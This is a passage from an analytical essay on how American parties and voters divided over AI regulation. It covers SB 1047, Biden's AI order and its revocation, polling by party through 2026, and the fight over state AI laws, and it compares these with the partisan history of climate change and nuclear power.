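On that evidence, the committee could agree on a body that tested AI for danger, while Republicans wanted to remove rules about equity. But a voice vote doesn't record who objected, and Cruz disliked the safety work as well. MeriTalk quotes him calling the institute "radical". Heilweil reported that he also accused companies of "absurd exaggeration that would make Arthur C. Clarke and Isaac Asimov laugh" and said they wanted laws that would favour them. Accelerationists made the same charge of regulatory capture, and a Republican aide made it against Biden's officials the same week.

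### The fight over SB 1047

California's SB 1047 is the best evidence that a bill on catastrophic risk need not divide people by party. Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced it in February 2024. It applied to models that cost more than $100 million to train and used more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, the same computing threshold as Biden's order. Developers would have had to write and follow a safety plan, be able to shut a model down, and hire outside auditors. The state could have sued them over harms such as mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage. The bill had no rules against biased AI.

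The bill's supporters included Hinton and Bengio, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, and Elon Musk, who had endorsed Trump the month before. One of its sponsors was Encode Justice, a youth group that had begun in 2020 by campaigning on a standard AI ethics issue, the use of risk-assessment software in California's courts, which it opposed. The group was now asking for a law to prevent catastrophes.

Several of the most prominent opponents were Democrats. Nancy Pelosi, the former Speaker of the House, called the bill "well-intentioned but ill informed", and eight Democratic members of Congress from California asked Newsom to veto it. One of them, Zoe Lofgren, had complained that it concentrated on hypothetical existential risks and largely ignored misinformation, discrimination and sexual deepfakes. She was using the distraction argument, which had begun among researchers, against a fellow Democrat's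 bill. The companies that opposed the bill mostly argued that it would slow innovation or harm open-source AI.

The state Senate first passed the bill 32 to 1, then passed an amended version 30 to 9 in August. Newsom vetoed it in September. He objected that it covered only the largest models, although smaller ones could also be dangerous, and that it ignored whether a system was used in high-risk settings. That month he also signed more than a dozen other AI bills, including several on deepfakes. In this case, at least, legislators addressed both catastrophic and present harms.

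California is an imperfect test of how the national parties would have divided. Democrats held about three quarters of the seats in each house, so they alone could pass the bill or stop it. Many of the affected companies were based in the state, which gave Democrats local reasons to protect them. The fight shows that concern about catastrophe was not yet a distinctly Democratic position, but it is weaker evidence of whether Republicans in Washington would have accepted a similar bill.

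### The revocation of January 2025

Trump revoked Biden's AI order within hours of taking office on 20 January 2025. The White House's *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025) cancelled 78 orders and memoranda. The AI order was 59th on the list, between one on Covid-19 vaccination for federal workers and one on sanctions over violence in the West Bank. In the introduction, Trump attacked diversity programmes, open borders and "climate extremism", but did not mention AI. He also revoked the racial equity order that Biden had promised to build on.

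Trump signed a replacement three days later. In the new order (Federal Register, 2025), he said that America must develop AI "free from ideological bias or engineered social agendas". He told officials to find and undo anything from Biden's order that stood in the way of American dominance in AI. He also told them to write an action plan within 180 days, but did not mention catastrophic risk.

Trump justified the change as a fight against ideology, but one of its most immediate effects was to end a safety rule. Agencies had already finished most of the studies and guidance that Biden had asked for. According to *Trump signs executive order to cull Biden AI policies* (O'Brien and Parvini, 2025), the main requirement still in force was that companies report on their most powerful models before release. Trump also ordered a revision of the directives behind efforts to stop the government itself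 from using discriminatory AI, which put those efforts at risk.

Trump's list of cancelled orders left out the one Biden had signed on 14 January to speed up the building of data centres and their power supply, though it included one Biden had signed two days later. Republicans said parts of the data centre order matched their own goals, according to Bloomberg Government's *GOP Sees Opportunity for Trump in Biden's AI and Energy Order* (2025).

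### Whether catastrophic risk or discrimination was the trigger

Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, blamed Biden's October 2023 executive order for the party conflict. In a statement that Defense One published, he said that Biden had "quickly politicized this issue" by acting alone on such a scale, just as Congress was making progress. The timing partly supports him, since national Republican leaders had no settled position against AI regulation before the order but had one nine months later. But the order gave a national target to a conflict that had already begun. The complaint about "woke AI" was already spreading in January 2023, and Colorado's legislators had divided by party over discrimination in 2021.

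His order involved all four of Jacobson and colleagues' triggers. He defined part of the problem as inequality and used emergency powers as his policy tool. Civil rights advocates were among the stakeholders who welcomed the order, while business groups and technology investors attacked it. By tying AI to racial equity, he also placed it in a policy area the parties had been fighting over for decades.

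Of these, anti-discrimination policy probably did the most to make opposition to the order a Republican cause. This explanation fits the platform's phrase "Radical Leftwing ideas", the list on which Trump placed the order, and the amendment that Cruz got passed. It also fits the Ipsos poll, in which Republicans were less keen on the order's measures for criminal justice and healthcare than on its safety tests.

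The argument that catastrophic risk triggered the party conflict relies on the early attacks on Biden's order, which had invoked emergency powers mainly to get information about dangerous models. But critics such as Rounds objected to the powers and did not deny the danger. The clearest exceptions were Cruz, who ridiculed the danger, and Marc Andreessen, who criticised the computing threshold and had discussed AI policy with Trump over dinner. They would probably have fought an order that dealt only with safety, but they would have found it much harder to persuade other Republicans that testing whether a model could help with biological weapons was a left-wing idea.

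## Whether the division runs between the parties or inside them

By September 2026 the parties' leaders in Washington looked far apart on AI. Trump wanted companies to build faster and saw little need for new rules, while Democratic leaders in Congress called for urgent action. Basu (2026), in *Washington's AI paralysis*, called this a "staggering divide" and expected it to block most federal regulation until early 2029, whichever party controlled Congress. Voters seemed divided too. That month 53% of Democrats and 29% of Republicans thought AI's risks were very serious, according to YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026).

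Each party also quarrels internally. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 against a ban on state AI laws that Trump's own advisers had supported. Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon wants to restrain the technology investors who shaped Trump's AI policy. Some Democrats want to ban superintelligence and stop the building of data centres, while some Democratic governors compete to attract them.

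### Opinion by party since 2021

Pew Research Center (2025) asks Americans whether the increased use of AI in daily life makes them feel more excited than concerned, more concerned than excited, or equally both. *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life* (Anderson and Bishop, 2025) compares the answers by party since 2021. It omits the Republican figure for 2021, but Tech Brew's *Republicans and Democrats agree on one thing* puts the gap between the parties that year at about 15 points.

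The table shows Pew's results alongside three later polls. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* compares liberals with conservatives instead of Democrats with Republicans. Labow (2026) summarises the AP-NORC Center's poll in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*. Axios published the Harris Poll of May 2026.

| Answer | Date | Democrats | Republicans | Source |
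|---|---|---|---|---|
| More concerned than excited about AI in daily life | 2021 | 31% | about 45% | Anderson and Bishop; Tech Brew |
| The same | 2023 | 46% | 59% | Anderson and Bishop |
| The same | June 2025 | 51% | 50% | Anderson and Bishop |
| Trust the US to regulate AI effectively | March 2025 | 36% | 54% | Anderson and Bishop |
| Concerned that AI will end humanity | 2023 | 42% (liberals) | 45% (conservatives) | YouGov |
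| The same | September 2026 | 61% (liberals) | 44% (conservatives) | YouGov |
| Opinion of AI has improved in the past year | May 2026 | 35% | 44% | Axios |
| Expect AI to harm their own job prospects and pay | May 2026 | 40% | 32% | Axios |
| AI is developing too fast | September 2026 | 76% | 54% | Labow |

Republicans were the more worried party in 2021 and 2023. In 2025 Pew found the parties level, and Tech Brew reported that a consensus had emerged. Later polls suggest that the parties were level only briefly, as Democrats' concern rose and Republicans' fell. By September 2026, Democrats were 22 points more likely than Republicans to think AI was developing too fast.

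Pew and AP-NORC asked different questions, so some of that change may come from the wording. The YouGov figures are a better guide because YouGov measured the same worry in 2023 and 2026. Conservatives were more worried than liberals by 3 points in 2023, but liberals were more worried by 17 points in 2026. Liberals' worry rose by 19 points over that period, while conservatives' hardly changed.

If elite cues explain the gap, Republicans might have stopped worrying because they heard Trump dismiss the danger. Pew's results fit that explanation, since Republican concern fell by 9 points between 2023 and 2025, but YouGov's fit it less easily. The hacks by AI agents in 2026 might have alarmed conservatives too if Trump had not reassured them. Or liberals may have turned against AI because they associated it with Trump and the billionaires around him. Polls from two dates can't separate these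 explanations, but an experiment could if it showed people the same warning with and without a reply from Trump.

Liberals and conservatives moved apart in the debate over catastrophic and present harms from AI in about three years, whereas ordinary Democrats and Republicans took about two decades to follow their parties' activists on abortion.

### Why similar questions get different answers

A Republican voter may fear AI, dislike OpenAI, trust Trump's officials to deal with the danger and want compulsory safety tests. Pollsters who ask about only one of these views will get very different impressions of how partisan the subject is, depending on which one they choose.

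Trust in government probably depends heavily on who runs it. In March 2025, two months into Trump's second term, Pew found Republicans 18 points more likely than Democrats to trust the United States to regulate AI effectively. The European Union already had a strict AI law, and 54% of Democrats trusted it to regulate AI effectively, compared with about a third of Republicans. Democrats were more supportive of regulation itself, so trust in American regulation is a poor measure of support for it.

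Opinions of technology companies also became more partisan after Trump returned to office. In 2024 OpenAI's reputation score in the Harris poll was 1 point higher among Republicans than among Democrats. By 2026 the gap was 12 points, and the gaps for Nvidia, Meta and X had widened too. Anthropic's gap was only 1 point, although earlier that year it had infuriated the administration by refusing to lift safeguards against the use of its models for mass domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons. It ranked 15th out of 100 companies overall, while OpenAI ranked 68th. If Republican voters simply copied the administration's view of each company, Anthropic should have had a large gap in the Democrats' favour.

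The public is much more united on the broad idea of rules. In September 2026, 86% of Americans wanted AI developers to be required to meet independent safety standards, even if this slowed development, and 9% were opposed, according to the Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). If Republicans make up about 30% of adults, then about 70% of them would not be opposed even if every opponent were a Republican. AP-NORC found that similar shares of both parties wanted the government to make human control of AI and the protection of workers high priorities.

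Support is lower when a pollster mentions the government. *Artificial Intelligence Issue Favors Democrats*, a Rasmussen Reports poll from the same month, found that nearly two-thirds of voters wanted government regulation of AI. The two surveys had different samples, but Republican state legislators were similarly wary of formal regulation in 2021.

The parties also disagree about what AI policy should prioritize. Ortutay and Sanders report in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (2026) that Republicans gave more weight to economic growth and competition with China, and Democrats to limiting environmental harm. PBS News' *The one issue where Republicans and Democrats are unified before the midterms* (2026) describes growing public concern about AI's effects on the environment. Voters in both parties can worry more about these effects than they used to and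 still disagree about whether limiting them should come before growth.

### What education and work explain

Some differences between Democrats and Republicans have little to do with politics. In *The Politics of AI*, Bloom and Makridis (2026) used a Gallup panel of American workers and found that 30.1% of Democrats and 25% of Republicans used AI frequently at work in early 2026. This gap alone does not show that Democrats are keener on AI or that Republicans distrust it.

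But Democrats are more likely to have degrees, and graduates are more likely to have jobs in which AI is useful. Suppose that 40% of graduates and 15% of everyone else use AI often, regardless of party, and that 60% of Democrats and 40% of Republicans are graduates. Then 30% of Democrats (0.6 × 40 + 0.4 × 15) and 25% of Republicans (0.4 × 40 + 0.6 × 15) will be frequent users. These invented numbers reproduce the real gap almost exactly, even though graduates of both parties are equally likely to use AI in the example.

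Bloom and Makridis found a similar pattern. When they compared workers with the same level of education, the gap became too small to distinguish from chance. When they also compared people in the same occupations and industries, Republicans were slightly more likely to use AI.

The raw gap can still matter politically, because senators represent voters with the jobs they actually have, and a party with more office workers may want different laws from one with more truck drivers. But a difference in behaviour between the parties shouldn't be treated as a difference in belief without checking.

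The fear of losing a job to AI was harder to explain in this way. Bloom and Makridis found no clear party difference through 2025, but a gap of 4.2 percentage points had opened by early 2026. In May the Harris poll put a similar gap at 8 points, with Democrats more worried. Axios suggests that age is part of the reason, because young people lean left and fear for entry-level jobs, but it can only be a small part. Gen Z was the most pessimistic generation in that poll, at 42%, and millennials were the least, at 33%. Age alone could produce an 8-point gap only if nearly all Democrats were in Gen Z and nearly all Republicans were millennials.

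### Which party voters trusted on AI

Polls in September 2026 differed on which party voters preferred on AI. If AI had become an ordinary party issue, most voters would know which party they preferred on it. *Voters give edge to GOP over Dems on AI* (Rothschild, 2026) reported a small Republican lead in a New York Times/Siena poll, while Rasmussen gave Democrats a significant advantage. In the Quinnipiac University Poll's *Generic Ballot For Control Of U.S. House* (2026), registered voters preferred Democrats by 42% to 29%. AP-NORC found 23% for the Democrats and 21% for the Republicans, effectively a tie.

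The answer options explain some of this. AP-NORC let people say that they trusted neither party, and 39% did, while nearly 20% trusted both equally. Quinnipiac recorded "no difference" only when voters volunteered it, so people with a slight preference had more reason to name a party. The options can't explain the Republican lead in the Times poll, though, and many people probably hadn't made up their minds. In Quinnipiac's poll, 16% offered no opinion on which party was better on AI, compared with 4% to 6% on health care, immigration and the other issues.

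Only about half of Democrats and half of Republicans told AP-NORC that their own party was better on AI, and about 30% of each trusted neither party. Among all adults, 67% disapproved of how Trump was handling AI.

### Germany and Britain

The American pattern may owe a lot to American politics. *What do people expect from Artificial Intelligence?* (Jungherr and Rauchfleisch, 2025) surveyed 1,800 Germans and 1,756 Americans about how AI companies should adjust their systems' output. People in both countries strongly supported adjustments for accuracy and safety. They were less supportive of reducing bias and of having AI depict a fairer society than the one that exists. Political ideology mattered more to support for this last aim in the United States than in Germany.

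Jungherr and Rauchfleisch also expected party to matter less in Germany, because German parties have fought less over digital policy, except among supporters of the Greens, a party that has campaigned for strong rules on hate speech and misinformation. This was a prediction about the moderation of AI's output, not a finding about extinction or about regulation in general. It suggests only that Germans don't share the American quarrel to the same degree, and a German party could still start one.

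Britain offers better evidence about governments than about voters. The Labour government that took office in 2024 kept the AI Safety Institute that its Conservative predecessor had founded, whereas in the United States Biden's reporting rule ended after the presidency changed parties. British voters could still be divided by party even though their leaders kept the same policy.

### Vance's speech in Paris

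American leaders had more definite positions than their voters did, though not always consistent ones. In February 2025 Vice President JD Vance told an international summit in Paris that he had come to talk about AI's opportunities, not its safety. He warned that too much regulation could kill the industry, and that large companies might ask for safety rules to protect themselves from competitors. The second warning repeated Andreessen's argument about bootleggers. The United States then declined to sign the summit's declaration, although Biden's administration had signed the one at Bletchley.

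UnHerd (2025) described Vance's speech as "a careful political balancing act" between Republicans, though Democrats could take it as proof that Republicans had abandoned AI safety. Vance promised the deregulation and victory over America's rivals that technology investors wanted, and he promised to put American workers first, as populists wanted. He reconciled these promises by predicting that AI would make workers more productive and create jobs. If AI instead replaces many workers, his promises to the investors and the populists will conflict.

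### The fight over state laws

The Republican factions soon had to choose whether to let states enforce their own AI laws. In May 2025 the House passed Trump's budget bill with a moratorium that would have stopped states from enforcing most of those laws for ten years. Supporters argued that companies couldn't follow fifty sets of rules. Opponents replied that Congress had passed almost no rules of its own, so blocking state laws would leave people with hardly any protection.

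The moratorium was easy to miss in such a large bill, and most of the opposition came after the House vote, according to Transformer's *How MAGA learned to love AI safety*. The opponents came from across the political spectrum. They included the left-wing senators Ed Markey and Bernie Sanders, union leaders, religious conservatives, Bannon and the Republican congresswoman Marjorie Taylor Greene, who had voted for the bill and said she had not known the moratorium was in it. Seventeen Republican governors also asked Congress to remove it.

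The opponents of the moratorium on state AI laws didn't share a view of AI. Governors wanted to defend their states' powers, and religious conservatives wanted to protect children from harmful chatbots. Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Republican from Tennessee, wanted to preserve her state's law protecting musicians from AI imitations of their voices. She negotiated a weaker, five-year moratorium with Senator Ted Cruz, then withdrew her support and proposed removing it altogether.

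The Senate was less united than its 99 to 1 vote against the moratorium on state AI regulation suggests. Once Blackburn's deal with Cruz had collapsed, the moratorium's supporters knew they would lose, and even Cruz voted to remove it, so not all 99 senators necessarily wanted states to regulate AI. But Republican leaders couldn't hold their party together on a measure the technology industry badly wanted, even inside Trump's most important bill.

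That autumn they tried to add preemption to the annual defence bill and failed again. On 11 December Trump acted without Congress. A president can't cancel state laws, so his order told the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge them in court, and the Commerce Department to list the ones it considered too burdensome. States with laws on that list could lose some federal broadband money. Trump singled out Colorado's law against algorithmic discrimination, which fit his party's older complaint about left-wing ideas in AI.

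The order also called for a federal law to replace the states' rules, but Trump said it should preserve state protections for children. That exception addressed one of the main conservative objections to the moratorium. Republicans had accused Biden of bypassing Congress on AI, and Trump was now bypassing it too, after his own party had helped to defeat the moratorium.

### Trump's statements in autumn 2026

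By the following September, the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google were asking for slower development. On 13 September, in Ireland, Trump blamed the warnings on "a lot of negative forces" "bringing up things that won't happen", and said that "Whoever wins AI wins." The next day, while Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, was on stage at a conference run by David Sacks's podcast, Trump phoned him and called the fear of AI a hoax. Scripps News' *Trump downplays need for AI guardrails as industry leaders call for regulation* (2026) contrasted Trump's position with the companies'.

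Two weeks later he and a group of company leaders signed an accord that included internal and external reviews of AI. Its main limitation was that it was voluntary, as the title of the Associated Press' *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026) indicates. In early November, days after his party lost both houses of Congress, Trump told 60 Minutes that AI's dangers were manageable, that he didn't mind guardrails and that he would work with Democrats on them. He added that he didn't want rules to leave the United States far behind China, according to Reuters' *Trump says AI risks can be managed, signals openness to guardrails* (2026).

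This was a smaller change of policy than it seemed. Ingham (2026) reported in *Trump rejects calls to slow AI as Amodei urges global limits* that Trump had already said in September that guardrails could be added. On 19 November he told foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management but that his government opposed "any form of robust regulation", according to Bloomberg. Throughout the autumn he accepted voluntary checks and rejected anything that might slow American companies.

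The president's statements about the danger itself changed more. In September he said that the disasters people feared wouldn't happen, and in November he said they were risks to manage. A Republican who worried about losing control of AI was therefore contradicting him in September but not in November. If elite cues are as strong as Levendusky's account of sorting suggests, polls taken after November should show conservatives worrying more, unless they paid more attention to the word "hoax".

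### Populists and the technology right

*The AI safety debate is confusing* (McQue, 2026), a guide for the American broadcaster NPR, describes many competing voices and ideologies instead of two sides. The six people pictured with the guide include Gebru, Hinton, Amodei, Sacks and Bannon. Sacks and Bannon both worked for Trump in the White House, but they disagree about AI at least as much as most Democrats and Republicans do.

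Sacks belongs to the technology right, a group of investors and executives, including Andreessen, who moved towards Trump around 2024. Republican populists distrust large technology companies and worry about what AI will do to jobs, families and religious life. Many of them also worry about catastrophe. In October 2025 Bannon signed a public statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe and the public supports it. Susan Rice, Barack Obama's former national security adviser, also signed it.

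Josh Hawley, a Republican senator from Missouri, has done the most to turn these worries into legislation. In 2025 he and the Democrat Richard Blumenthal proposed requiring developers to submit the most advanced AI systems for government testing before release. He also wants to keep children away from companion chatbots, and by September 2026 he was investigating AI's "existential risk". Hawley sees present harms and catastrophic risk as reasons to distrust the same companies, so the researchers' old quarrel over which should come first hardly arises for him.

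Observers can easily exaggerate the populists' strength, because Bannon and Hawley are famous and journalists enjoy an unlikely alliance. Justen's *A guide to the AI tribes* cites Bannon and the Democratic senator Elizabeth Warren taking the same side on an AI bill. Justen discloses that his employer, a centre for journalism about AI, receives money from Coefficient Giving, the largest funder of AI safety. The defeat of the moratorium is better evidence than the famous names, because governors and senators with no particular interest in superintelligence helped defeat it.

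Elections can also loosen party discipline. Mike Rogers, a Trump ally running for the Senate in closely divided Michigan, said that Amodei's warning in September had convinced him that "we must slow down development". Mike Johnson, the Republican Speaker of the House, took a position between Rogers's and Trump's. He rejected an emergency moratorium on AI development and, like Sacks, told companies they could slow down without a law. But he wanted Trump, congressional leaders and the companies to meet as soon as possible, and said he would call the House back to vote if anyone had a solution.

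### Democrats, the industry and data centres

Democrats agreed more on the need to act than on how to act. Obama was privately urging them to make AI a top priority, and Hakeem Jeffries, their leader in the House, called his members together in September to discuss what to do. Sanders, an independent who votes with the Democrats, and Representative Greg Casar wanted to ban superintelligence, pause the development of advanced AI and imprison offenders for up to 20 years. Senator Ruben Gallego wanted a bipartisan committee with the power to demand evidence. Senator Chris Van Hollen wanted OpenAI to let the government review its models for safety.

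Democrats also disagree about how close to be to the industry, as California's Democrats had shown in the fight over SB 1047.

The sharpest disagreement is over data centres, because they bring investment and construction jobs but also use local land, water and electricity. In June 2025 Josh Shapiro, the Democratic governor of Pennsylvania, celebrated Amazon's plan to spend $20 billion on data centres in his state. Six months later Sanders called for a national moratorium on building them. Construction unions tend to side with Shapiro and environmental groups with Sanders, and Democrats depend on both. Republicans are divided too. Trump wants data centres built quickly, while Ron DeSantis, the Republican governor of Florida, has proposed letting local governments refuse them.

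Hawley is closer to Blumenthal on safety testing than he is to Sacks, but the parties still differ in what their members argue about. Democrats mostly disagree among themselves about how strict the rules should be, while Republicans still disagree about whether there should be federal rules at all.

Cooperation across party lines has been better at stopping measures than at passing them. Bannon and Warren could both oppose a ban on state laws without agreeing on what any state law should say. To pass a federal law, they would have to agree on its text. In September John Thune, the Republican leader in the Senate, and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar were working on a fairly narrow bill that would make companies test for catastrophic risks and report them. If Trump vetoed it, overriding him would take two-thirds of both chambers, so 34 senators could stop a bill that most members of both parties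 wanted.

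## How climate change, nuclear power and Covid-19 became party issues

In 1990, Democratic and Republican voters worried equally about climate change. The split took about two decades to develop, and climate change now divides the parties as deeply as almost any other subject. Party leaders divided over nuclear power soon after an accident in 1979, and many of them later agreed again. Democrats and Republicans were behaving differently within weeks of the start of the Covid-19 pandemic.

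### Climate change before voters divided

Few Americans had heard of global warming before the hot summer of 1988, when scientists took their warnings to congressional hearings. Republican leaders did not reject the warnings at first. George H. W. Bush, running for president that year, promised to fight the greenhouse effect with the "White House effect". In 1992 he signed a United Nations climate convention, which set no binding limits on emissions.

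*A Cooling Climate for Change?* (Guber, 2013) used Gallup polls from 1990, 2000 and 2010 in which people said how much they worried about six environmental problems, including global warming. Guber combined the answers into a worry score from 0 to 18. In 1990 a liberal Democrat scored only about 1 point higher than a conservative Republican of the same age, sex, race, income and education. The difference grew to 2.1 points in 2000 and 4.5 in 2010. Members of Congress had tended to split by party on environmental votes since at least the 1970s, long before voters became this divided.

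Opponents of climate rules organised in the early 1990s, after the 1992 Earth Summit in Rio raised the prospect of international limits. *The Politicization of Climate Change and Polarization in the American Public’s Views* (McCright and Dunlap, 2011) describes how conservative foundations and think tanks, with support from oil and coal companies, tried to discredit the evidence of climate change and promoted a few scientists who rejected the mainstream findings. Reporters who wanted to give both sides then quoted these scientists alongside researchers whose views were shared by nearly the whole field.

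This tactic, organised doubt, aims to make a finding look unsettled so that governments will delay acting on it. Campaigners only have to keep the scientific argument going, not win it. Some had political as well as commercial motives. According to *Understanding the Political and Psychological Roots of Climate Misinformation* (Stecuła, Cook and colleagues, 2025), the historians Naomi Oreskes and Erik Conway traced the American campaign to three prominent physicists with strong anti-socialist views. After Republicans won control of Congress in 1994, their leaders began attacking climate science themselves.

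### The Senate's 95 to 0 vote

In July 1997, five months before countries met in Kyoto to agree on limits for greenhouse gases, the U.S. Senate approved the Byrd-Hagel resolution 95 to 0. Robert Byrd was a Democrat from West Virginia, a coal-mining state, and Chuck Hagel was a Republican from Nebraska.

The resolution opposed any climate agreement that exempted developing countries from commitments or would seriously harm the American economy. It had no legal force, but it was a warning to President Bill Clinton because a treaty needs the votes of two-thirds of the Senate. His administration signed the Kyoto Protocol in 1998 but never submitted it to the Senate.

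The senators were voting on a remedy, so they did not have to say whether they thought global warming was dangerous. In the resolution, they called the exemption for developing countries "environmentally flawed" as well as a threat to the economy. A senator who wanted a stronger treaty that included China and India could therefore vote for the resolution alongside one who wanted no treaty at all. The Senate's 99 to 1 vote on state AI laws in 2025 hid disagreements in much the same way.

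### When voters followed

In autumn 1997, Clinton's administration campaigned for the Kyoto treaty and opponents campaigned against it. Krosnick, Holbrook and Visser surveyed Americans immediately before and after the campaign (*The impact of the fall 1997 debate about global warming*, 2000). National opinion hardly changed, but the views of Democrats and Republicans had begun to diverge. According to Guber, this divide grew most among people who knew little about the subject and followed leaders they trusted.

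The table gives the percentage of each party's supporters who told Gallup that the effects of global warming had already begun.

| Year | Democrats | Republicans | Gap in points | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1998 | 46% | 47% | −1 | Guber |
| 2001 | 60% | 49% | 11 | McCright and Dunlap |
| 2004 | 57% | 42% | 15 | McCright and Dunlap |
| 2007 | 70% | 46% | 24 | McCright and Dunlap |
| 2010 | 70% | 29% | 41 | McCright and Dunlap |
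| 2026 | 82% | 28% | 54 | Gallup |

Between 2001 and 2007, the gap between the parties' supporters grew mainly because Democrats became more convinced. Over the next three years, belief among Republicans fell by 17 points, while belief among Democrats ended where it had started. Since 2010, Democrats have again become more convinced, and Republicans have hardly changed.

Around the time Republican belief fell, a deep recession began, Barack Obama became president and promised to limit emissions, and someone leaked climate scientists' emails, which sceptics read as evidence of fraud. The emails can't explain most of the fall, because Republican belief had already dropped to 32% in Gallup's 2009 poll, months before the leak. The recession may explain some of it, since belief among Democrats also fell by about 8 points that year. But the recession can't easily explain why Republican belief was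 no higher in 2026.

The gap appeared earlier on other questions. In 1997, 36% of Democrats and 21% of Republicans expected global warming to seriously threaten them in their lifetimes, according to Gallup's *Partisan gap global warming grows*. In 2001, 72% of Democrats and 52% of Republicans blamed human activity for warming. By 2026 the figures were 90% and 28%, according to Gallup's *Climate Change Concern Near Its High Point in U.S.* Only 6% of Republicans worried a great deal about the problem that year, the lowest figure Gallup had recorded.

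People who felt well informed about global warming were more divided along party lines. In McCright and Dunlap's data for 2001 to 2010, 62% of Democrats and 44% of Republicans who claimed a limited understanding of global warming said its effects had begun. Among people who said they understood it very well, the figures were 79% and 37%, which widened the gap from 18 points to 42. This may be because people who follow the news also know what their party thinks. But the question measures confidence more than knowledge, and a committed partisan may feel well informed without being so.

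### Whether doubt or Democrats drove Republicans away

The best-known explanation for the partisan split over climate change is an organised campaign to spread doubt. Stecuła and colleagues cite an analysis of 91 organisations opposed to climate action that together took in just over $900 million a year. This figure overstates the size of the campaign because it covers the organisations' whole income, and many of them also worked on taxes, schools and other subjects. But they had enough money to publish books, brief politicians and supply sceptical guests to television programmes for decades.

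Eric Merkley and Dominik Stecuła doubted that this material had reached many voters directly. In the Breakthrough Institute's *Unbalanced*, they report that people and groups who denied climate science appeared in no more than a quarter of news articles on the subject between 1984 and 2014. The share of coverage that stressed scientific uncertainty fell from nearly 45% in 1997 to about 10% in 2014. The parties moved apart over the same period, which makes it hard to blame the press alone, though a quarter of articles is still a lot for a view that almost no climate scientists held.

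Republicans heard much more about climate change from Democratic politicians than from their own. At times Democratic politicians appeared in over half of news stories about climate change, and at least 90% of their messages favoured climate science or action. Al Gore, Bill Clinton's vice president, released the documentary *An Inconvenient Truth* in 2006, and the next year he featured in more than half of Fox News's stories on the subject. Republican politicians appeared less often, and their messages were less consistent. Under President George W. Bush, fewer than 20% of those messages cast doubt on the science.

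An elite cue can repel people as well as attract them. A Republican who knows little about the atmosphere but dislikes Gore may conclude that global warming is a Democratic cause. In *Party Cues in the News*, Merkley and Stecula (2020) tested this idea with nearly 200 opinion polls and an automated analysis of news coverage. Changes in Democratic messages tended to come before changes in Republican scepticism. In their experiment with 3,000 Americans, Republicans became more sceptical after learning that Democratic politicians endorsed climate science.

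The experiment is stronger evidence than the polls, because a new climate bill could put Democrats in the news and also alarm Republicans, without the coverage causing the alarm. But its participants were volunteers from an online marketplace for small tasks, and reading one message isn't much like hearing from Gore for years. The analysis of news coverage could also miss an organised campaign to spread doubt that reached voters in other ways. McCright and Dunlap count the radio host Rush Limbaugh among the leading opponents of climate science, and Merkley and Stecuła accept that the campaign may have influenced Republican politicians.

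Carmichael and Brulle found in *Elite cues, media coverage, and public concern* that signals from politicians, campaigns by advocacy groups, the weather and the economy all affected public concern about climate change between 2001 and 2013. Publicising scientific information had no effect. They measured how worried the public was overall, not the gap between the parties.

A comparison with evolution shows that conservatives who doubted climate change weren't simply rejecting science. Tesler (2017), in *Elite Domination of Public Doubts About Climate Change (Not Evolution)*, found that conservatives who followed the news were more likely to doubt global warming, which politicians argued about constantly, but no more likely to reject evolution.

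Both explanations can be true. In their 2025 review, Stecuła and colleagues include both industry campaigns and the backlash against Democrats. They point out that left and right disagree about climate change most in countries that depend heavily on fossil fuels, such as the United States and Australia, which suggests that economic interests matter. Germany's mainstream parties accepted the science, although the far-right AfD has since challenged it.

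Republican leaders could have sent different signals, but doing so was risky. Voters take cues from politicians, who also learn from what happens to their colleagues. Bob Inglis, a Republican congressman from South Carolina, supported a carbon tax and lost his party's primary in 2010.

### Disliking the remedy and denying the problem

Most proposals for limiting climate change involve taxes or regulation, which many conservatives already opposed. Campbell and Kay (2014), in *Solution Aversion*, argued that people who dislike the proposed remedy for a problem become less willing to believe that the problem exists, even though their dislike has no bearing on whether it does.

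In one experiment, Democrats and Republicans read a statement that global temperatures would rise by 3.2 degrees in the 21st century. Some then read about a remedy based on government regulation, such as a carbon tax, and others about a free-market remedy, such as new green technology. Among Republicans, 22% of those who read about regulation believed that temperatures would rise at least that much, compared with 55% of those who read about the free-market remedy, according to Duke University's *Denying Problems When We Don't Like the Solutions* (2014). The remedy made no difference to Democrats' answers.

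Liberals did something similar when the subject was crime. Campbell and Kay asked people about violent break-ins and proposed either tighter or looser gun laws as the remedy. When the remedy was looser laws, supporters of gun control were more likely to play down how often break-ins happened.

The experiments were small, with between 120 and 188 participants each. Even if 47 Republicans had read each version of the climate text, the margin of error on the 33-point difference would be about 18 points either way. The effect was probably real, but its size is uncertain. Republicans may also have taken the word "regulation" as a sign that Democrats were behind the proposal, in which case the experiment was partly measuring the effect of party cues. Stecuła and colleagues note that carbon taxes, which economists often recommend as a market-friendly remedy, are less popular with Republicans than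 with Democrats. In other experiments, people in both parties liked a climate policy more when they heard that their own side had proposed it.

The dispute over catastrophic risk from AI resembles the one over climate change because the usual remedy for both is for government to restrict private companies. In the 2021 survey of state legislators, many Republicans worried about AI's risks but did not want formal regulation. If solution aversion works as Campbell and Kay describe, some of those Republicans will resolve the conflict by deciding that AI isn't so dangerous. The theory also suggests that they would more readily believe in the same danger if the remedy were product liability or better military defences.

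The main difference between climate change and AI is who would pay for a campaign to cast doubt on the danger. Oil and coal companies had a common interest in making global warming look uncertain, but the heads of several leading AI companies have warned publicly that their own products might cause a catastrophe. Chipmakers and investors could still pay for a campaign, and some investors already fund efforts to defeat candidates who want strict AI rules. But it is harder to persuade the public that a danger is imaginary when some of the people selling the product say it is real.

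### Nuclear power: competing stories and an accident

American leaders of both parties promoted nuclear power in the 1950s. President Dwight Eisenhower, a Republican, told the United Nations in 1953 that atomic energy could be used for peaceful purposes as well as for war, and Congress opened the industry to private companies the next year. Some scientists and local residents worried about accidents and radiation, but neither party took up their cause.

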